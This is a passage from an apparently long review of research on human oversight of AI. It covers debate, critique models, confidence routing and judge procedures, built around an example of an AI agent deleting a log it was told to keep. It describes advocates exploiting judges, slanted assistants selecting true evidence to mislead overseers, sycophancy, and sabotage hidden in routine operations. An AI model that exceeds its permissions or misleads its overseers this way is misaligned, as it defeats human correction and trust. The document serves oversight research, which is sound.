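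These advocates used rhetorical tricks because the researchers told them to. Training could teach advocates to find such tricks for themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports good results from training with debate, but its researchers think that, with current models and rules, advocates will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### When neither side can find the flaw

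An honest advocate can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose the first advocate gives a 20-step technical argument that the new server can reconstruct the access record from other data. The argument depends on every step, and one is wrong. The second advocate has tried to reconstruct the record and failed, but can't tell which step is wrong. Halving the dispute no longer works, because the second advocate doesn't know which half to challenge. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the error, and would have to check 18 steps to have a 90% chance.

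The judge can't just reject long arguments, because a true conclusion may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and it is the main theoretical objection to debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, in which people debated physics questions and such arguments emerged in practice, though the experiments weren't designed to produce them.

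The original theory avoided the problem by assuming that the honest advocate had unlimited computing power and so could find any flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest advocate with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. The drawback is that the advocates must write out their whole argument in a form that a person could judge, instead of jumping straight to the one point in dispute. For a change to a company's software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

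The later protocol restores that ability by giving the advocates different jobs:

1. The *prover* breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that smaller claim, and the steps repeat until a person can judge what remains.

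If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. In the example, the estimator would express some doubt about each of the 20 steps, and the prover would have to show that one of those doubts was unreasonable. A prover that doesn't know where its argument fails can't reliably do this.

The same rule also defeats some true arguments. If the estimator gives each of the 20 steps a 95% chance and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 36%. If the prover instead offers 20 tests and needs at least 15 to be sound, the chance of that is over 99.9% at 95% each, so mild doubts no longer matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a false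 claim, stable or not, without much more computing power than the prover. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

These rules suit a judge who withholds acceptance when in doubt, because they treat an argument that nobody can check as a failed one. But the judge would reject an acceptable migration if its only defense were a long chain of exact steps. The proofs also assume that people judge the final, small claims correctly, though rhetoric and prior belief could still mislead them about those claims.

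### What people gain from debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early experiments in which the advocates had an advantage over the judge. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the advocates could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, though, judges in Khan's experiments agreed more with stronger consultants, and this made the judges less accurate because the consultant was wrong half the time.

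Two newer experiments tested whether debate can also correct what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two opposing GPT-4o advocates or a single consultant over three rounds, and judged the claims again. The advocates could cite sources. The study covered 448 sessions with two advocates and 448 with a consultant.

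Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one had. They then chose between a pair of more specific statements. They chose again after either reading a debate written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or talking to a consultant.

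| Share of judgments that were correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and colleagues:** everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| **Carro and colleagues:** everyone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Right general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
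| Wrong general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of this difference came from people with mainstream views, whom the consultant made less accurate. Skeptics improved with either kind of help, with no significant difference between the two kinds. But they started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general views can't have misled them much about these particular claims. The study is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief.

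In Carro and colleagues' study, participants with a wrong general belief started at 20% accuracy. Debate more than doubled that figure, though most of them were still wrong afterward. Across the whole debate group, 21% of people moved from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% moved the other way. With the consultant, 20% moved from wrong to right and 22.5% from right to wrong, yet people's confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after debate.

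The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group had only 92 people and happened to start about 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them, and they improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is still a worthwhile improvement, and close to the 7 points in Rahman and colleagues' study. The discussions afterward added almost nothing. When the researchers sorted people into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

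### When the single assistant is usually right

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time makes for a harsh comparison, since few companies would use an assistant that was wrong so often. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how judges would do with a better one. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in 37% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. A consultant that was right 70% of the time would therefore have matched debate's 70.1%, since 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 is about 70. With one that was right 90% of the time, judges would have scored about 79%.

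This assumes that people would trust a better consultant no more than they trusted this one. It suggests that a good single assistant could beat debate on average accuracy but still be much worse than debate when the assistant is wrong. Those cases can matter more for training than the average does.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. The assistant was an older OpenAI model that had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone knew that it was right most of the time, and could question it freely or press a button to ask for its answer. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

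Seeing the arguments for both sides made people defer less to the model. Participants initially gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being right. Someone who started there would typically have moved to about 85% without the arguments and about 77% with them. But accuracy didn't improve significantly overall. After talking to the model, people who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 69% of the time, both below the model's own 75%.

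When the researchers looked separately at the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Si and colleagues found a similar benefit in their fact-checking experiment, but reading both arguments made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Recchia and colleagues saw no such loss when their model was right, although the stated confidence of people who had read both arguments was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

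Even with this help, catching the model's mistakes was difficult. Across both groups, people ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceived competently or was consistently mistaken.

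### Why the results differ

These experiments gave judges very different amounts of new information. When advocates have read a text that the judge can't see, their debate can bring out a decisive passage. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite a study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges who could see everything the advocates could did little better with debate than when answering directly. The advocates in Rahman and colleagues' study could quote scientific papers, which may be why the judges benefited. Recchia and colleagues' model wrote its arguments from memory, and participants had no outside source to check them against.

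It also matters whether the judge knows which answer the assistant prefers. In an ordinary debate experiment, an advocate argues each side, and neither side is the model's own view. Recchia and colleagues' participants could see the model's own answer by pressing a button, and they knew it was usually right, so they could reasonably treat the argument for the other answer as an exercise. A judge who has already read the assistant's recommendation on the migration might discount the opposing advocate for the same reason.

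Debate can only improve a judge's answer if the judge starts out wrong, since hearing the opposing case can only mislead a judge who is already right. This may explain much of the difference between people and AI models in Carro and colleagues' results. Without any planted beliefs, the AI judges answered about 80% of the questions correctly before reading a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

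However, the title overstates the contrast. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a general belief, which was false half the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly after debate, by 7 and 10 points. The instruction also told the models to stay in character while remaining open to strong reasons, so when a model kept its assigned belief, it is hard to tell whether it was unpersuaded or was following the instruction.

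In these experiments, exactly one advocate was right, and nobody was asked to judge an AI system's conduct. Assigning sides creates a problem when people do judge conduct. Suppose 950 of 1,000 transcripts are acceptable and a company always assigns one advocate to argue that the agent misbehaved. A judge who is right 70% of the time about both acceptable and unacceptable transcripts will reject 35 of the 50 unacceptable ones, but also 285 acceptable ones. Irving and colleagues' original rules could avoid some of these mistaken rejections, because the advocates choose what to argue and may both say "acceptable". Whether a trained advocate would ever concede depends on whether judges reward it for conceding.

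Even a well-rewarded opponent can raise only what it has found. Rahman and colleagues used one model for both sides of each debate, as did Carro and colleagues, and a company might do the same to save money. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same things. If neither advocate connects the deletion at step 212 to the note at step 40, the judge will hear both cases about the migration without learning that the agent had read the instruction to keep the log.

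## What kind of help informs a judge without deciding for them?

Suppose the assistant does find the note at step 40. It could place the note beside the delete command and leave the rest to the judge, or it could add its reasoning, a recommended verdict and a confidence figure. Each addition saves the judge some work but also gives the judge something to defer to. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different combinations of these parts with a fact-checking assistant.

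### One assistant, ten displays

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The assistant, also a Gemini model, broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and then judged the whole sentence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers who did their own research.

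The assistant was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For 280 sentences this share was 62% or less, and on those the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time.

The researchers compared ten displays on these hard sentences, with about 70 people for each. One group had no help. One saw the assistant's search results, and another saw the results and the quotations it had selected. Six saw different combinations of reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone who had help also saw a warning that the help could be misleading.

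| Share of hard sentences judged correctly | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Two opposing outputs | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

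(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Quotations helped people when the assistant's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and judgments helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they left people far less accurate than those with no help. The two opposing outputs had little effect either way. People may have ignored them, because they contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

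The harm done by reasoning and judgments is better established than the advantage of quotations. People who saw quotations did significantly better than people who had no help, but not significantly better than most of the groups that saw reasoning or judgments.

The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. If people reacted the same way to other sentences, the display with reasoning and judgments would produce more correct verdicts than quotations once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. A company that measured only average accuracy might therefore choose a display that makes its judges much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes.

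Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance. In a further test, people could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their sentences right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, the accuracy of people with no help rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than people with no help. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, by contrast, larger payments had reduced overreliance.

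### Sending the uncertain cases to people

A company can also use the assistant's confidence to choose which cases people see. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62% and had several people vote on each of the other 280.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Assistant, with hard cases sent to unaided people | 89.3% |
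| Assistant, with hard cases sent to people who saw quotations | 91.3% |

The last arrangement got about 69 more sentences right than the assistant did alone. Routing worked because the assistant's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the assistant's on the hard sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

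No person saw the sentences the assistant was confident about. By a rough count, these contained 125 of the 167 errors that remained under the best arrangement. In the migration case, an assistant that confidently classed every deleted log as routine cleanup would never send one to the judge, so the quality of the display would make no difference.

### The same help after practice

Some of the improvement to 91.3% probably came from experience. The group that saw quotations could include people who had taken part before, while the unaided group came from the first round.

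In a later round, with a more practiced pool, unaided people judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, and seeing quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the AI's judgments and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided people. Routing still worked, but its accuracy was nearly the same with unaided people (90.3%) as with people who saw quotations (90.5%).

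Practice may not be the only reason, since less able people may have stopped taking part. But the result matters for a company whose judges read transcripts every day. These judges will have more experience than most people in the first two rounds, so quotations may help them less, and a recommendation may do more harm.

### Does it work for deception?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual questions, long texts, expert knowledge and deception. More than 420 people answered them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers then tried routing on 1,586 of the questions, leaving out one source on which the model was almost always right.

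Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not help identify them. On the three sets about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence may therefore be a poor way to decide which transcripts a judge should read.

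One of the three, SHADE-Arena, is unusually close to the judge's task because it is about sabotage by AI agents. GPT-5-mini was right on 57.8% of the cases, and a majority vote of people was right on 42.2%. People caught warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage embedded in routine operations. The deleted log is closer to the second kind, so a judge would probably need the assistant's help to notice it.

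Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's top answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Some people fixed on the first answer and dismissed the second even when it was right.

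The two answers mostly helped people agree with the model when it was right, and gave them little help in catching its mistakes. The researchers describe this pattern as overreliance, but overreliance would mean that people did worse than they would have alone, and apparently they did not.

In another approach, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered only those where its confidence was low. In small samples, this improved accuracy by 25 points on long stories and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It did not improve accuracy on any of the three sets about deception. The model had divided those conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions were about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that divided up the migration this way might leave out the question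 of whether the agent was allowed to delete the log.

### Research after seeing the answer

A judge who distrusts the assistant can investigate for themselves. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues allowed far more time for this than most experiments do. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, people first gave their own estimate, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems.

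On average, this research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The total shift toward GPT-4's answer was smaller when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so people did learn something. But their confidence in wrong answers also rose in a second wave of the study, in which they earned $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the argument, whether or not it settled the question. A judge could easily do the same with the migration. The assistant might report that the service works, the tests passed and the disk was nearly full. The judge could confirm all three and become more confident in a verdict of "acceptable", although none shows that the agent had permission to delete the log.

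Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The questions did not improve accuracy overall, as people who had them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. In the first wave, the questions made people slightly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

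Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, though two others scored near the bottom. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but these figures give no evidence that starting from GPT-4's answer made the research more productive.

### Knowing when to override

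The difficulty also arises with AI systems other than language models. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with many kinds of AI system. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

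The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which researchers used the same interface for three tasks, including these two:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
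|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the advice. This would help explain why the fact-checking assistant could be useful on the 280 hard sentences, where people were more accurate than it was. It also suggests that help will become harder to design as assistants improve, because judges will know better than the assistant in fewer cases.

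Across the 106 experiments, showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible exception. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the right answers, the combination did about 0.3 standard deviations better.

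Feedback may have taught people which explanations to trust. The evidence is weak because only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from people who had feedback, and the estimate for those 24 is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Making the answer cheap to check

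*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler account of why explanations so often fail. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. The explanation doesn't need to show how the AI system reached that answer. For example, anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by tracing it to the exit. Highlighting words in a movie review doesn't let a person verify the system's judgment of the review, because the system may have highlighted the praise and underestimated the criticism.

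Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI system did better than either did alone. Explanations never clearly had this effect in the other 24. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and they already knew the results. One of the five is Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where people may have done well on the exam questions by answering the ones they knew and deferring to the AI system on the rest.

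The fact-checking results partly fit the account. People can check a quotation from a web page but not a confidence figure. But all of the displays made people slower than they were with no help, and search results alone slowed them the most. If quotations made checking easier, they did so by making the time more productive.

The maze example also shows that verification can work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that it has none. Similarly, an assistant can show that the migration was unacceptable by pointing to two steps, which the judge can read in two minutes. To show that it was acceptable, the assistant would have to rule out a fault in any of the 340 steps, and no short list of steps can do that.

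To check some claims, a judge has to compare alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the path to one exit barely helps, because the person must still work out the other two. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Likewise, if the assistant argues that deleting the log was the least harmful way to free disk space, the judge needs to see what else was on the disk, because even accurate quotations from the log can't settle that claim.

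### Critiques that point to a flaw

A critique uses this asymmetry because it is a claim that a particular fault exists in a particular place. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers had also asked people to write some misleading summaries, and the critiques helped readers find the intended flaws in those 50% more often.

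A critique can also identify an omission. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A reader can confirm this in the story. An equivalent critique for the migration would be "The report does not mention that step 212 deleted the file named in the note at step 40."

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the method to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. To train and test it, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. These descriptions served as an answer key, which the task normally lacks.

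CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", so it checked whether a file's path began with that folder's path. CriticGPT quoted the check and explained that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who had missed the flaw could then confirm it in moments.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones. When reviewers started from its comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

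If a critic invents a fault, a judge may reject AI behavior that was acceptable. The judge can avoid this by checking the quoted steps, as the reviewers did, so a cautious critic mainly takes up the judge's time. A missed fault is more serious because the judge has no comment to check.

A critic can correctly judge a solution to be flawed without finding the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. They tested whether newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, recognized a flawed solution and whether the models identified the error the experts had found. One part of the collection consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its error.

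The same could happen with the migration. Suppose a critic invents a breach of the agent's permissions and the judge rejects the transcript because of it. The label is correct, but the judge still doesn't know about the log. If the next agent deletes a protected file and the critic makes no such complaint, the judge will probably accept that transcript.

### When the critic is silent

When a critic reports nothing, the judge's conclusion should depend on what the critic normally finds. Suppose 80% of transcripts are acceptable, and an honest critic finds the fault in 70% of the unacceptable ones and never invents one. If it reports nothing, the chance that the transcript is unacceptable falls from 20% to about 7%. But if the critic never reports deleted logs, its silence is no evidence that the logs are intact.

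An AI critic can leave a fault out of its critique even when nothing has pushed it to do so. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw. The gap between the two abilities showed no clear trend toward closing as models grew, which suggests that even large models may contain relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. A company could ask for both a critique and an estimate of whether something is wrong, then look more closely at transcripts with a high estimate and no stated fault.

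That remedy depends on the estimate being honest, and so do the results above. The fact-checking assistant, GPT-4, GPT-5-mini and CriticGPT all made mistakes, but the researchers gave none of them a reason to favor one verdict across all cases. In Saunders and colleagues' study, the people under review wrote the deliberately misleading summaries, while the critic was there to help the evaluator.

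This matters most for the display that did best, which showed quotations from web pages. Jain and colleagues used software to guarantee that each quotation was word for word, but the assistant still chose which ones to show. When its verdict was wrong, its quotations may still have included evidence for the right verdict, because it was searching for the truth. A slanted assistant would leave that evidence out, just as it could show three passes out of ten.

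The search results offer some protection, because they show what the assistant looked for. A judge could notice that it had never searched the migration transcript for the deleted file's name. But the judge would have to think of that search, and the people who saw only search results did no better than those with no help. None of these experiments tested how people judge when an assistant deliberately picks true quotations to support the wrong verdict, so a company can't assume that removing the recommendation from a slanted assistant's report would leave its judges free to reach their own verdicts.

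## Can rules of procedure or a second AI keep the verdict independent?

A company can control when the judge sees the assistant's report, as well as what the report contains. The simplest rule is that the judge reads the transcript and records a verdict before opening the report, and may revise the verdict afterward. This also shows the company which verdicts changed after the judge read the report.

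### Deciding before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this rule as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Under the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Under the ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

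| Share of meals where people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time under the ordinary designs and 48% under the forcing designs, but people who had no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing designs lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer first over waiting half a minute.

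People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked or trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so judges who choose their own procedure might pick one that protects them poorly.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than it helped others, but the difference was clear only when they scored both the choice of ingredient to replace and the choice of replacement. When they scored the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts when the AI was wrong (21 and 17 points).

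A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), applied forcing to longer AI output. In it, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than those who did neither. Doing both did not help significantly, although people rated it the most helpful.

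The evidence that looking for assumptions helps is weaker than it seems, because in an adjusted analysis in the same paper, this group was less accurate than the group with no exercise. The idea still suits the migration, since a judge who questions the assumptions behind "routine cleanup" has a reason to search for the deleted file's name. But GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions in this experiment, and a slanted assistant writing them could ask about everything except the file.

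### Clinging to a first verdict

Committing to a verdict first can also make a judge ignore good help. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool that was more accurate than they were. Eleven saw the tool's output immediately, and eight had to record a diagnosis first. After seeing the output, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, which was about 5% of the judgments that had disagreed with it.

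When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag right away reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to their own judgment first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who committed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small for a study of 19 people. The radiologists who committed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a second opinion would have been most useful.

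People sometimes give up their first answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law school entrance questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. On the law school questions, people who disagreed with ordinary advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. Only 36% of first answers had been right, so people had little reason to defend them. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, so a practiced judge may stick to a first answer more than most participants in these experiments.

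People are probably also less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own first answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the AI and the person were right, so confident people being correct more often does not fully explain the result.

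In the migration case, a judge reading alone would probably miss the connection between steps 40 and 212 and record "acceptable". When the assistant's report then shows the note beside the delete command, the judge may cling to this wrong verdict and look for a reason why the note doesn't apply. There is some evidence that a specific accusation can overcome this. In a qualitative review of their questions about deception, Xu and colleagues describe cases in which an AI flag led people to reconsider behavior they would have dismissed as harmless. But they had sorted these cases by whether people ended up right, so the review doesn't show how often a flag succeeds.

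A company could also send disagreements to a second judge who has not committed to either verdict. In the earlier example, where the assistant was right 90% of the time and the judge 75%, the second judge would read 300 of the 1,000 transcripts. The second judge should not know which verdict came from the assistant, or they could defer to it in the same way.

The assistant should not see the judge's first verdict either, because a sycophantic assistant may repeat it even when it is wrong, and the judge may take the repetition for independent confirmation. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) describes a study in which over 90% of models' answers to philosophical questions matched views that users had expressed when introducing themselves. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for survival,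 first on their own and then with an AI assistant. Training people to write better prompts made the assistant copy their wrong rankings less often, but its advice still reflected their errors.

### Warnings and training

A warning is easier to add than a new procedure. Bo and colleagues tested ordinary advice, advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers law school questions on which people's first answer differed from the model's.

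| Share who switched to the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad. The other two made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but seem to have made them less likely to follow right advice too. The reminder didn't help in this way when people estimated the number of beans, and it didn't significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a message that appears every time. Their participants answered only four questions each, while a judge might see the same reminder thousands of times.

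General instructions to be skeptical have done worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), people classified images with the help of advice that gradually became less reliable, and some were told to remain skeptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the research center behind the study, this instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* is more encouraging because, according to its full title, a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. Among people who were warned, 93% said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned.

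Short lessons can have the same drawback as highlights. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had 36 high school students solve math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong. Students who first read a text of about four minutes on how ChatGPT works and where it fails accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% for the other students, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% for the others. Because the study had so few students, the text may still have reduced overreliance moderately.

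Longer training may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course in AI literacy improved how students used a language model in a science task. But knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily help people recognize persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored higher on AI literacy overall than a control group, but not significantly higher on recognizing AI persuasion or its influence on them.

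### A second AI that watches the first

A company could use a second AI system to decide when to warn the judge, instead of attaching a warning to every report. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a *warden*. The warden reads the conversation between a person and an AI adviser and can send the person private notes, but it can't block or change what the adviser writes.

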